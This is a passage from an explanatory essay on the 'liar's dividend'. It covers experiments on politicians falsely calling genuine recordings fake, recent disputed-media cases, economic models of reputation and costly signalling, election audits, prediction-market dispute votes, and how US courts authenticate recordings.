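When the evidence was text, politicians helped themselves by falsely calling it fake. In the first experiment, doing so cut the share of people who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Schiff and colleagues noted in an article for Brookings, a Washington research institute, that the claims worked even on people from the other party.

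Three of the four tests with video showed no benefit. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party feeling was strong. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment. Stronger party feeling, greater awareness of deepfakes or chance might explain the result.

The failures against video make sense for 2021, when few people could have made a convincing video of a politician, so viewers were right to believe what they saw. They would have less reason to believe such a video now.

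Some of the liar's dividend may be much older than AI, since politicians have always been able to deny things. In one of the text experiments, calling the story misinformation gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology did. It gained only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The claims also raised support for the politician more reliably than they lowered belief in the scandal. Most of the experiments found no clear fall in belief. In the last one, participants were asked more precisely whether the politician had really made the remark, and the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 35%. General trust in the media did not fall in any comparison with a politician who stayed silent. In another experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain in support, although that gain was only 0.08.

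### A German experiment that found a dividend for video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result in early 2024. They recruited participants through German-language social media and a survey-sharing platform. Of the 226 people who completed the study, they excluded 44 for careless answers, and most of the remaining 182 were students. Each watched a genuine clip of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words in a speech, and imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the clip a deepfake, and the others read an apology.

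On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians averaged about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology, a gap of roughly one standard deviation. Participants also rated whether the clip had been manipulated, from 1 ("not") to 7 ("manipulated"). The averages were about 4.7 after the claim and 3.7 after the apology.

These gaps are hard to interpret because the lie was compared with an apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so the gap in leadership ratings may reflect the harm done by apologising more than the benefit of lying. Apologising also implies that the video is real. Without a group that read no response, nobody can tell whether the lie raised doubt about the clip or the apology lowered it. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, doubt about the clip accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point difference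 in leadership ratings. They chose the apology because it was the customary response to video evidence before deepfakes, and they suggest adding a condition in which the politician does not respond.

The apology is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the American text experiment also included an apology and found a gap only a tenth as large. The type of scandal and the question asked afterwards probably matter too. The Germans rated leadership ability, to which drunkenness is directly relevant, whereas the Americans said whether they would vote for or give money to someone who had made an offensive remark. Apologising for a remark can even make the person seem decent.

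The German participants also had less reason to believe the clips. About half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to viewers, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. Hardly anyone in Germany would have known the two state politicians. Slurred speech is easy to suspect, since slowing down a recording can make a sober person sound drunk. Even people who had read Phelan's apology rated his clip at 4.09, just past "undecided". Fake videos had also improved by 2024, and the press had discussed them for longer.

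The two studies show that a politician's response can shift how people judge a genuine video. They do not show how much a politician gains today by lying rather than staying silent. Neither study used the video generators of 2026, and the German one was too small to detect an effect like the 0.14 that the American study found in 2022.

A false accusation can also come from someone posing as a neutral authority. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed Dutch participants a genuine political video about the EU's climate programme, the Green Deal. Some then read an invented fact-check that called the video either misinformation or a deepfake. Both labels lowered the video's credibility, and the effect remained three days later. Labels shown three days after the video also lowered its credibility. Participants found the deepfake label less credible than the misinformation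 label, and neither changed their views on climate policy. People who want to discredit footage may therefore do better to dispute its accuracy than to call it a deepfake.

### What general warnings do

Public campaigns that warn people about deepfakes could help liars if they also make people reject genuine material. Suppose viewers judge ten real clips and ten fakes. If a warning leads them to reject four more fakes and no more real clips, they have become better judges. If they reject four more of each, they have become more suspicious but no better at telling real clips from fakes.

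*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow in which a general warning about deepfakes made people disbelieve the clips they watched, whether real or fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment gives a more hopeful picture. Warning people that deepfakes exist lowered the official's guilt rating about twice as much after the fake confession as after the genuine one, so about half of the drop for the fake seems to reflect doubt about any video and half better judgement. However, the warning did not make people more likely to say that the video was a deepfake, so a survey measuring only whether people thought a clip was fake would have missed the effect.

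Even after a more specific warning, people still have to find the fake. Lewis and colleagues showed British participants four genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise and one well-made deepfake. Without a warning, 32.9% noticed something out of the ordinary, about the same as the 34.1% in a group that saw only genuine clips. Another group was told beforehand that at least one clip was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of them picked out the deepfake alone, and nearly half marked more than one clip as fake. Among those who marked a single clip, roughly four in ten chose correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing. The warning helped some people, but it also led many to reject real clips.

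Lewis and colleagues conclude that such warnings work only if people trust whoever issues them. A warning attached to one clip avoids casting doubt on others, but it has to be accurate, since people also discounted the genuine confession in Clark and Lewandowsky's study when a label called it fake. Training may work better than warnings. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, a 2026 study, reports that analysts became better at telling real images from generated ones. But this may not carry over to most people scrolling through a feed, who aren't paid to examine images carefully as analysts are.

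### A café video nobody needed to fake

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread online that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. On 15 March he posted a video of himself joking in a café near Jerusalem. Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the clip was a deepfake and that no such event had taken place, according to IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, viewers then went through the clip frame by frame and pointed to coffee that stayed still in the cup, a pocket that seemed to jump and stains that vanished. Video compression made the coffee look still and the pocket seem to jump, and the stains vanished at a cut.

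Journalists took about two days to establish that Netanyahu's café visit was real. PolitiFact matched beams and shelves in the video to footage of the café's interior from September 2025, and the café had posted its own pictures of the visit. These checks didn't require spotting AI defects or trusting the Israeli government. Netanyahu also released a second video, in which he chatted and posed for pictures with people outside, but sceptics replied that a ring had disappeared from his finger.

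Posts like these show that some people would not accept the evidence, but not how many, because viewers who believed the video had no reason to dissect it. The episode still took up fact-checkers' time. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said in the lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) that "verifying everything is incredibly exhausting" and that not everyone has the resources to do it. There was also some reason for suspicion. The previous autumn, the lab had found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

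Viewers in this case rejected a true recording on their own, without anyone lying to escape blame. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, calls such a recording a "perceived AI deepfake". Rejecting real recordings can be dangerous in an unstable country. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped spur a failed coup.

### Denials that protect someone

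A case from Iran fits Chesney and Citron's prediction better. During protests before the war, a video showed a protester sitting in the street as heavily armed police advanced. The New York Times confirmed that it was authentic, but supporters of the government dismissed it as AI-generated, according to Metodo Viral. The denial served the police, and it only had to give the government's supporters a reason not to believe the protesters.

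Leaders can also raise doubt without denying any particular recording. Four days after riots broke out in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. He was partly right. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, checked clips for the Australian news agency AAP and found that some were AI-generated and others were old or from elsewhere. But the riots also produced plenty of genuine footage, and Macron did not say which images he meant, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*. Fact-checkers therefore cannot confirm or refute his accusation, and anyone incriminated by the genuine footage can cite the accusation to cast doubt on that footage.

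### The White House's altered photograph

Officials can also give people good reason to doubt genuine pictures. On 22 January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had joined a protest inside a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. About 30 minutes later the White House posted a version in which she was crying, according to Newser's *White House Posts Altered Arrest Photo of Minn. Protester* (2026). It looked realistic, and nothing showed that it had been altered.

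People spotted the alteration the same day, mainly because Noem's version was already public and anyone could compare the two. The Intercept (2026) also ran the image through Google's detector for its SynthID watermark. The first test indicated that someone had used Google's AI tools on the picture, but later tests gave different results, so a newsroom relying on the detector alone could have reached either conclusion.

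The White House did not claim that its picture was real. An official answered the criticism with "The memes will continue", according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. The official was treating the image as a joke, although the White House had published it on an official account as a picture of an arrest. The next day Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest (Fortune, 2026).

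Her video did what Rini says recordings should do, which is let a person with little power contradict the authorities. But it could do so because people believed it, and the White House had just shown that a realistic picture from an official source could be false. Honest officials lose trust too, because a citizen who remembers the altered photograph has good reason to ask for more than a picture the next time the government publishes one, as the Star Tribune's journalists did with the photograph of Alex Pretti's gun.

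### How often verifiers see false claims of fakery

WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, in which forensic experts examine disputed material sent in by local journalists and fact-checkers. About a third of the cases involve authentic material that somebody has wrongly called AI-generated, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). In one case, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana said that a genuine recording of his campaign speech had been doctored.

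WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, says that the force takes on some of the most difficult cases. Easy ones never reach it, so the figure does not mean that a third of deepfake claims are false. The third also includes both liars and people who are honestly confused, and the two groups call for different remedies. In an interview published in March, WITNESS (2026) described all of these cases, including denials of the real disaster in Valencia, as examples of the liar's dividend or of "plausible deniability", but its later comment on elections attributes some cases to confused audiences.

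The share can also stay constant while the number of false claims grows. If the force received 30 false claims of fakery among 90 cases one year and 60 among 180 the next, the number would double but the share would still be a third. The better figure is the proportion of damaging recordings later shown to be genuine that their subjects had called fake. Researchers could collect such recordings from courts, where litigants also call recordings fake, and from inquiries and newsrooms.

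### Measuring whether the dividend is growing

Counting denials shows how often people try the tactic, but not whether it works. To measure that, researchers could run the same experiment every year on genuine clips that nobody has seen before. They would randomly assign viewers to read nothing from the person in the clip, a plain denial, or a claim that the clip is AI-generated. The dividend is how much more the AI claim helps the person than silence does, and comparing the AI claim with a plain denial shows how much of that benefit comes from blaming AI. Researchers should ask viewers whether they support the person, believe the event happened and think the clip is fake, because these answers didn't move together in existing experiments. Detecting a change in the dividend of 0.1 standard deviations between two years would take about 3,100 people in each group each year.

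They would also need to know how much doubt is reasonable, because people ought to become more sceptical when there are more fakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* provides a formula for a clip that carries no signature and has passed a detector:

chance that the clip is fake = π(1 − s) ÷ [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f)]

Here π is the share of all clips that are fabricated, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, f is the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags, and c is the share of genuine clips that carry a signature. Suppose nobody signs clips, and the detector catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips. If 20% of clips are fabricated, a viewer should assume a 10% chance that a clip the detector doesn't flag is fake. If 40% are fabricated, the viewer should assume a 23% chance. Investigators could estimate π by tracing a random sample of disputed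 clips to their makers.

In the yearly experiment, the researchers could give viewers the detector's result and ask how likely each clip was to be fake. If the average answer for genuine clips rose from 10% to 23% over the same period, the increase in fakes would justify the extra doubt. If it rose to 35%, guilty people would be benefiting from 12 points of unjustified doubt.

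## How reputation and costly signals make an institution believable

When any recording could be synthetic, an institution cannot end a dispute by producing one. People then have to decide whether to take its word, and they have good reason to do so only if the institution would be unlikely to make the same claim if it were false. Economists have studied when this holds, such as when a speaker has too much to lose by lying or does something that would be too damaging for a liar to do.

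### What a lie costs

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Dishonest people can build credibility this way too, and Sobel describes when they gain by exploiting it.

In a simple version of the problem, a news agency gains G from telling one lie, and q is the chance that its audience finds out. Being believed is worth V to the agency each year. The discount factor d is the share of its value that a benefit keeps when it arrives a year later. If nobody ever believes an exposed liar again, the agency loses dV + d²V + d³V and so on, which adds up to dV ÷ (1 − d). Honesty pays if

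G < q × dV ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose a lie would gain the agency G = 10, being believed is worth V = 2 per period, and the agency discounts each future period by a factor of d = 0.9. Its future credibility is then worth 18, so it stays honest only if the probability of exposure, q, is above 10/18, or about 0.56. An institution with a short future has less reason to be honest. For a government that expects to lose office soon, d might be 0.5. Its future credibility would then be worth 2, and even certain exposure would not deter a lie worth 3.

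The temptation to cheat also varies. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, shows that a borrower with fluctuating profits is harder to trust than one who earns the same average steadily, because the arrangement has to hold even in the year when keeping the loan is most attractive. An agency that has reported football results correctly for decades had nothing to gain from getting them wrong, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a lot to gain from lying. Cabral's lenders respond by lending less in bad years. Readers could similarly ask for more corroboration when a claim would greatly benefit the institution making it.

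### How fakes weaken reputation

Reputation partly depends on recordings, so it can't fully replace them. Suppose a leaked recording would expose the agency's lie with probability 0.6. While everyone believes recordings, q is 0.6 and the expected loss from lying is 10.8, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the agency stays honest. If half of its audience accepts the excuse that the recording is a deepfake, the expected loss falls to 5.4 and the agency does better by lying.

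Fakes also give dishonest institutions a better excuse. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people who give stock-market tips based on inside information. Because honest insiders are sometimes wrong, dishonest ones can mislead investors repeatedly without anyone being sure that they lied. Similarly, an outlet or ministry that knowingly publishes a fake can say that the forger fooled it.

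Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an outlet is dishonest. In any year, a dishonest outlet has a 50% chance of publishing a fake, and an honest one has a 1% chance. If the outlet publishes a fake, the reader should raise their estimate that it is dishonest to 85%. But if fakes are so good that an honest outlet has a 10% chance of publishing one, the reader should raise the estimate only to 36%.

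Audiences then have to decide how long to punish a mistake. Cabral's model applies to an agency that spends a share e of its income on checking. A year's reporting turns out wrong with probability α if the agency checks, and always if it doesn't. After a bad year, readers desert the agency for T years. Checking remains worthwhile if

d(1 − dᵀ) ÷ (1 − dᵀ⁺¹) > e ÷ (1 − α)

With d at 0.9, e at 0.5 and α at 0.1, a two-year boycott is enough to make checking worthwhile. If better fakes raise α to 0.3, the boycott must last four years, so readers punish honest agencies more often and for longer. Once α passes 0.44, no boycott is long enough.

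Readers can boycott a source that lies only if they have another one. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses repeated exchanges in which the listener has no other source of information. Listeners might threaten to ignore a liar for ever, but the threat is not credible, because once a lie is exposed both sides would rather return to honest communication. If the audience in the earlier example forgives the agency after seven years, the agency loses only 9.4 even when exposure is certain, which is less than the 10 it gains from the lie. Armies and prison services are often the only source on what happens inside their perimeter, so they lose less by lying than a newspaper with competitors does.

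For reputation to work, the liar must also be unable to start again under another name. In Cabral's model, trust collapses if new names are free, because sellers can cheat, disappear and come back as someone else. A website that opens a month before an election and closes a month afterwards has no reputation to lose. Audiences are right to be wary of unfamiliar names, although this also penalises honest newcomers.

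### Whether fakes make a good name worth more

Fakes could also strengthen reputation by raising V, since a reliable source is worth more when others get worse. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this in early 2025 with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper that employs one of the authors. About 8,500 readers tried, in a quiz, to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and only 28% of their answers were right. Another 8,700 took a quiz about where pictures came from.

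The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly lowered their trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. But they visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often over the next three days. After five months, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions than in the other group.

Subscribers who stay longer make a newspaper's future more valuable. Those who took the other quiz cancelled at roughly 10% a year. If a newspaper could cut that by a third permanently, d would rise from 0.9 to about 0.93, and its credibility would be worth 28 instead of 18. It would then stay honest at any q above 0.36. This is a generous reading of one quiz taken by loyal readers, and even so the newspaper would not stay honest if deniable recordings reduced q to 0.3.

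### Playing to the audience

*Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, showed that news outlets competing for a reputation for accuracy will slant their reports towards what their audience already believes. Readers who cannot check a report reasonably suspect an outlet that contradicts what they think they know. Gentzkow and Shapiro illustrated this with a firefight in the Iraqi town of Samarra in late 2003. Fox News emphasised the dozens of Iraqis whom American troops had killed while fighting off ambushes. Al Jazeera emphasised that commanders had no proof of that number and that the only bodies at the local hospital were those of civilians.

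Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the minister took the bribe. The reader knows that half of all outlets are reliable and always find the truth, while the other half guess by tossing a coin. The reader also assumes that each outlet reports what it finds. If an outlet reports that the minister is guilty, the reader's belief that the outlet is reliable rises from 50% to 64%. If it reports that the minister is innocent, that belief falls to 17%. A reliable outlet that has found the minister innocent would therefore gain credibility by falsely reporting guilt.

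Gentzkow and Shapiro found that this bias shrinks when the audience later learns the truth from an independent source. In the example, conclusive proof of innocence would show that an outlet that had reported guilt was only guessing, and belief in an outlet that had reported innocence would rise to 67%. The good outlet does better by telling the truth if it thinks the chance of such proof emerging is above 42%. Fakes make conclusive proof rarer, so they strengthen the temptation to flatter the audience. Surveys of trust also call for caution, since people who say they trust an outlet may partly mean that it agrees with them.

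### Signals a liar could not afford

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers could recognise able applicants when everyone claims to be able. His answer was that a degree can separate them even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to earn. The general condition is

cost of the signal to an honest sender < benefit of being believed < cost of the signal to a dishonest sender

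Suppose employers pay graduates 10 more than other workers. If able people think a degree is worth the effort for any pay rise above 5, and less able people only for one above 15, only able people will get a degree, and employers will be right to treat it as a sign of ability. If a machine makes the work so easy that everybody would do it for any pay rise above 5, everybody will get a degree and employers will no longer be able to use it to identify able people.

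This has already partly happened with job applications. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, describes how honest signalling broke down on an online marketplace for freelancers when AI made applications easy to write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that before one such site, Freelancer.com, introduced an AI writing tool, employers strongly favoured bidders whose cover letters fitted the job. Afterwards, scores based on past reviews counted 22% more when employers chose whom to interview. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but this did not win them more interviews.

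Employers fell back on reputation when letters became easy to write. A well-written report with professional charts used to provide some weak evidence that an institution had done some work, but it no longer does. An institution now needs signals that are still hard for liars to produce.

### Speaking against one's own side

An institution might become more believable by citing a statement that hurts the person making it. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested such statements on the rumour that President Obama's 2010 health law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010 he showed about 1,600 Americans different versions of a news story. Some read only the rumour, and others also read a rebuttal from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Some versions also quoted either a Democrat or a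 Republican senator who rejected the rumour.

Opponents of the law had spread the rumour, so a Republican had little reason to deny it unless it was false. If a Republican senator would deny 20% of false rumours that hurt the other party but only 1% of true ones, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 20. If a Democrat would deny 95% of the false ones and 80% of the true ones, the ratio is only about 1.2.

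The results fit this reasoning but are not conclusive. Every rebuttal raised the share of people who rejected the rumour by about ten points compared with reading the rumour alone, and the differences between rebuttals could have been due to chance. Among the 55% of participants who passed two attention checks, the Republican's denial was the most effective version for both Democrats and Republicans, but its lead over the Democrat's denial was still not statistically significant. A week later, the share who rejected the rumour after reading the Republican's denial had fallen by about ten points.

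Among attentive participants, support for the law itself was also lowest after the Democrat's denial, and significantly lower than after the Republican's. People may have read the Democrat's denial as an attempt to win support for the law. An institution accused of bias would benefit from having someone from the other side present its findings, though such people are hard to find when their own side punishes them for it. After the 2020 election, even a Republican attorney general's denial of fraud did not visibly change the polls.

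### Corrections, open data and inspection

Admitting a mistake is embarrassing, but published corrections meet Spence's condition for a costly signal only if they retract something the newspaper would have liked to be true, or if outsiders count the errors it leaves uncorrected. Otherwise, a dishonest newspaper can correct misspelt names every day and leave its invented stories alone. Corrections may also fail to earn trust, since Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found in a 2023 study that they made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered trust in the outlet.

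An institution can also publish its data and working, so that anyone can repeat the analysis. This takes time and occasionally sacrifices some privacy, but a dishonest institution also risks exposure. That risk is falling. In 2023 Italian eye surgeons used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to invent clinical trial data that favoured one operation over another. Specialists found signs of fabrication, such as too many ages ending in 7 or 8 and patients whose recorded sex did not match their names. Later models are much better at statistics and could avoid such mistakes. Open data are now convincing only if outsiders can check them against something the institution does not control, such as the hospital's own patient records.

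Inspectors can make that comparison if the institution lets them in. An inspection means little if the institution decides what the inspectors see, which was one weakness of the programme that certifies Content Credentials products. An honest party may also have reasons for keeping inspectors out. Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq truthfully said that it had no weapons of mass destruction. But it had obstructed inspectors for years and cooperated only partly when they returned. American investigators later concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. In Spence's terms, full openness was a signal that Saddam thought would harm him more than being believed would help him, and his adversaries took his reluctance as evidence of guilt.

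### Audits that can change the winner

Election officials can use a more rigorous form of inspection, the risk-limiting audit. They read randomly drawn paper ballots by hand until the sample strongly supports the announced result or they have counted every ballot. If the full count shows a different winner, it replaces the announced result. The risk limit, often set at 5%, is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner.

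The statisticians' rule for stopping an audit uses a likelihood ratio. In a version that Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, the auditors start a running total at 1. If the announced winner of a two-candidate race has a reported share s of the vote, each ballot for the winner multiplies the total by 2s and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − s). The total measures how much more probable the sample is if the announced result is right than if the race was a tie. The auditors stop when it reaches 20. If the announced winner had tied or lost, the total would reach 20 in at most one audit in 20.

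If the announced winner's share is 55%, each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the running total by 1.1 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9, and the auditors need about 600 ballots on average. At 51% they need about 15,000. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the electorate. Joe Biden's margin in Georgia in 2020 was about a quarter of a percentage point, which would have required a sample of roughly a million ballots, so officials counted all the ballots by hand instead.

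These audits meet Spence's condition better than any other signal here. An honest official spends a few hours counting, while one who rigged the machines faces at least a 95% chance of exposure. An audit that cannot change the result would pose no risk to a cheat. Hand counts sometimes change results. After a 2022 primary for a county commission seat in Georgia, candidate Michelle Long Spears noticed that the machines had recorded no election-day votes for her in several precincts. A hand count moved her from third place to first.

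An election audit protects the result only if auditors check the original paper ballots. If someone can replace ballots in storage, the audit will confirm the fraudulent result, and if auditors look at scanned images instead, a forger can synthesise the images. The ballots must also be chosen in a way nobody can control. Colorado, which ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, has people roll ten-sided dice in public to generate the random numbers used to select them.

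Hostile auditors can be the most convincing if they report honestly. In 2021 Arizona's Republican-led Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a company whose chief executive had promoted claims of election fraud, to recount Maricopa County's 2.1 million ballots. The recount found 99 more votes for Biden than the official tally and 261 fewer for Donald Trump, who continued to say that he had won.

### Staking money on the truth

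In some online systems, people back their claims with money. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, leaves disputes over which bets won to UMA, a system run by the holders of a digital token.

According to NexusFi, a site for traders, someone first proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone can challenge the proposal, and if nobody does within two hours, the market pays out. A second challenge sends the question to a vote of token holders, weighted by the number of tokens each holds (The Defiant, 2026). Voters who side with the majority earn rewards, and the others lose a little of their stake.

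The bond by itself does little to deter a false proposal. If a false outcome would earn the proposer $100,000, the risk of losing $750 deters them only if the chance of a challenge is above 99.3%. Honest results depend mostly on the vote and on people with money on the other side watching the market.

Many bettors thought the vote went wrong in a $7 million Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's proposed minerals deal. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that someone proposed resolving the market as "yes" although the two sides had not reached an agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but a large token holder cast a substantial number of votes for "yes", and that result stood. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but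 did not refund them.

The penalty falls on people who lose the vote, whether or not they are right. A holder with enough tokens to decide the result can therefore vote falsely without penalty, while honest opponents are penalised. The holder's remaining risk is that a scandal makes the tokens less valuable. Someone with $10 million in tokens and a $3 million bet would still gain from a false vote if it cut the token's price by less than 30%.

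Such conflicts of interest are common. The Wall Street Journal analysed the votes in May 2026. According to The Defiant's summary, the ten largest accounts cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets. At least 60% of active voters had links to live Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, which a court would not allow a juror to have. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, says the problem is a growing concern because prediction markets are attracting larger institutions.

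Large majorities do not end the complaints either. In a market on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a deal, 87% of the votes were for counting Israel's truce with the Lebanese government as one. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that one trader who lost $567 complained to token holders without success.

Both UMA disputes were about what the words of a bet meant, not forged evidence. They still show that a willingness to stake money can be a sign of wealth or a financial interest as easily as of honesty. Staking works better when the people who decide have nothing to gain from a particular answer and lose something for a wrong verdict even if they win the vote. UMA's newer contracts allow an approved list of proposers and larger bonds, according to the security firm OpenZeppelin, so the system is acquiring some of the appointed authorities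 it set out to replace.

### Which signals AI can synthesise

Much of what an institution offers as a sign of honesty reaches the public as a file, which AI can generate. A liar would still have difficulty faking whatever the file refers to.

| Signal | What AI can synthesise | What a liar still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Polished report | All of it | Nothing |
| Statement against interest | A recording of the speaker | A speaker who does not deny it |
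| Correction | The text | Nothing, if the error was trivial |
| Open data | A plausible data set | Outside records that match it |
| Inspection | The inspectors' report | Inspectors willing to support it |
| Election audit | Scans of ballots | Access to the stored paper |
| Staked money | Nothing | Enough money |
| Long reputation | A website with thirty years of back-dated articles | Copies that other people kept at the time |

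A reporter can expose a forged statement attributed to a real senator by telephoning the senator, so statements against interest remain useful when the speaker is alive and reachable. They are much weaker when the source is anonymous, as many whistleblowers have to be. Anyone can now invent an insider who confesses on camera with a blurred face. Journalists who know the person's identity can vouch for the confession, but readers are then relying on the newspaper's reputation.

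A long record is hard to forge only if outsiders hold copies of it. Institutions can make this easier by giving rivals, libraries or foreign archives a daily hash of everything they publish. An honest government could do this at almost no expense, but one that planned to alter its old photographs or statements would have a reason to refuse, because outsiders could detect the changes.

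## How courts decide whether a recording is genuine

Courts have stronger tools for testing a disputed recording than other institutions, because a judge can order people to testify and hand over their phones. Courts also have written rules about when a jury may see a recording. In the United States, the federal rules took effect in 1975, long before anyone could fake a convincing video on a laptop.

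### The low bar for showing a jury a recording

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that offers a recording to authenticate it, or show that it is what the party says it is. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine, even if the judge is not persuaded. In a bribery trial, prosecutors could show a clip of a minister if a waiter who was in the room testified that it matched what he saw.

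Under Rule 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can testify that a recording is what it is claimed to be. For a long time this was almost the only way to get a photograph into evidence. According to *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026), courts that were wary of photographs treated them like diagrams, which illustrate what a witness says and prove nothing on their own. Surveillance cameras made relying on witnesses impractical because they often film events that nobody saw. Courts then began to admit footage if a party showed that the process behind it was reliable, for example by having a shop manager explain how the camera worked.

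Parties can also use circumstantial evidence to show that a recording is genuine. In *Mooney v. State* (2024), Maryland's highest court let prosecutors use a home security video of a shooting without calling the camera's owner. The victim recognised the scene, although he had not seen everything the camera recorded. In *People v. Goldman* (2020), New York's highest court allowed a rap video from YouTube in a murder trial, partly because YouTube certified when it was posted and partly because of who and what it showed. The same court had been stricter in *People v. Patterson* (1999), excluding a shop's surveillance tape because nobody who had seen the robbery or run the camera vouched for it.

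The Maryland and YouTube rulings both gave some weight to a recording's contents, which made sense when few people could fabricate the right street, car and faces. A forger can now do so easily, so the victim's testimony and YouTube's certificate deserve more of the weight.

A party may also document the chain of custody, the record of who has held an item since it was collected. Gaps usually don't keep a recording out, but the other side can point them out to the jury. Since 2017, an expert has been able to certify in writing that a copy's hash matches that of the data on the original device. The certificate shows that the copy is unaltered, but an exact copy of a fake would also have a matching hash.

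Once the judge admits a recording, the other side can cross-examine the witnesses and call its own experts. The jury then decides whether the recording is genuine and how much it proves. A judge who admits a recording has therefore not ruled that it is genuine, although a juror might easily think so.

Rule 902 treats newspapers and sealed, signed public documents as authentic without a witness, unless someone shows otherwise. This rule benefits a government that fabricates documents as much as an honest one.

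### Fabricated witnesses in a housing case

In 2025 Victoria Kolakowski, a California judge, identified two deepfake videos in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked her to rule for them without a trial and submitted videos of supportive witnesses, including Geri Haas. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reproduces much of her order. In two videos Haas showed little expression, the footage looped and her lips did not match her words. Kolakowski compared them with a third video that seemed genuine, and found that the accent, pauses and gestures were very different. In another exhibit, someone had pasted a man in colour onto a black-and-white picture from a doorbell camera.

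At a June hearing, one plaintiff said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable, according to EDRM, an organisation that sets standards for handling electronic evidence. She also tried to blame Haas for the video. Kolakowski answered that the file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus, a model too old to run Apple's AI tools. This was Kolakowski's weakest point, since a forger can use other software and edit metadata. The comparison with the genuine video was much stronger.

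On 9 September the judge dismissed the case as a punishment for submitting false evidence. She declined to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution, calling that "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". In November she refused to reconsider, according to Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

Dismissal does little to deter someone who would probably lose honestly. Suppose a plaintiff has a 10% chance of winning $100,000 with honest evidence and a 60% chance with a fake if it goes undetected. If the only penalty is losing the case, cheating has the higher expected payout unless the chance of detection is above 83%. The fakes Kolakowski identified were also crude. She suspected several other exhibits but wrote that she did not have the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

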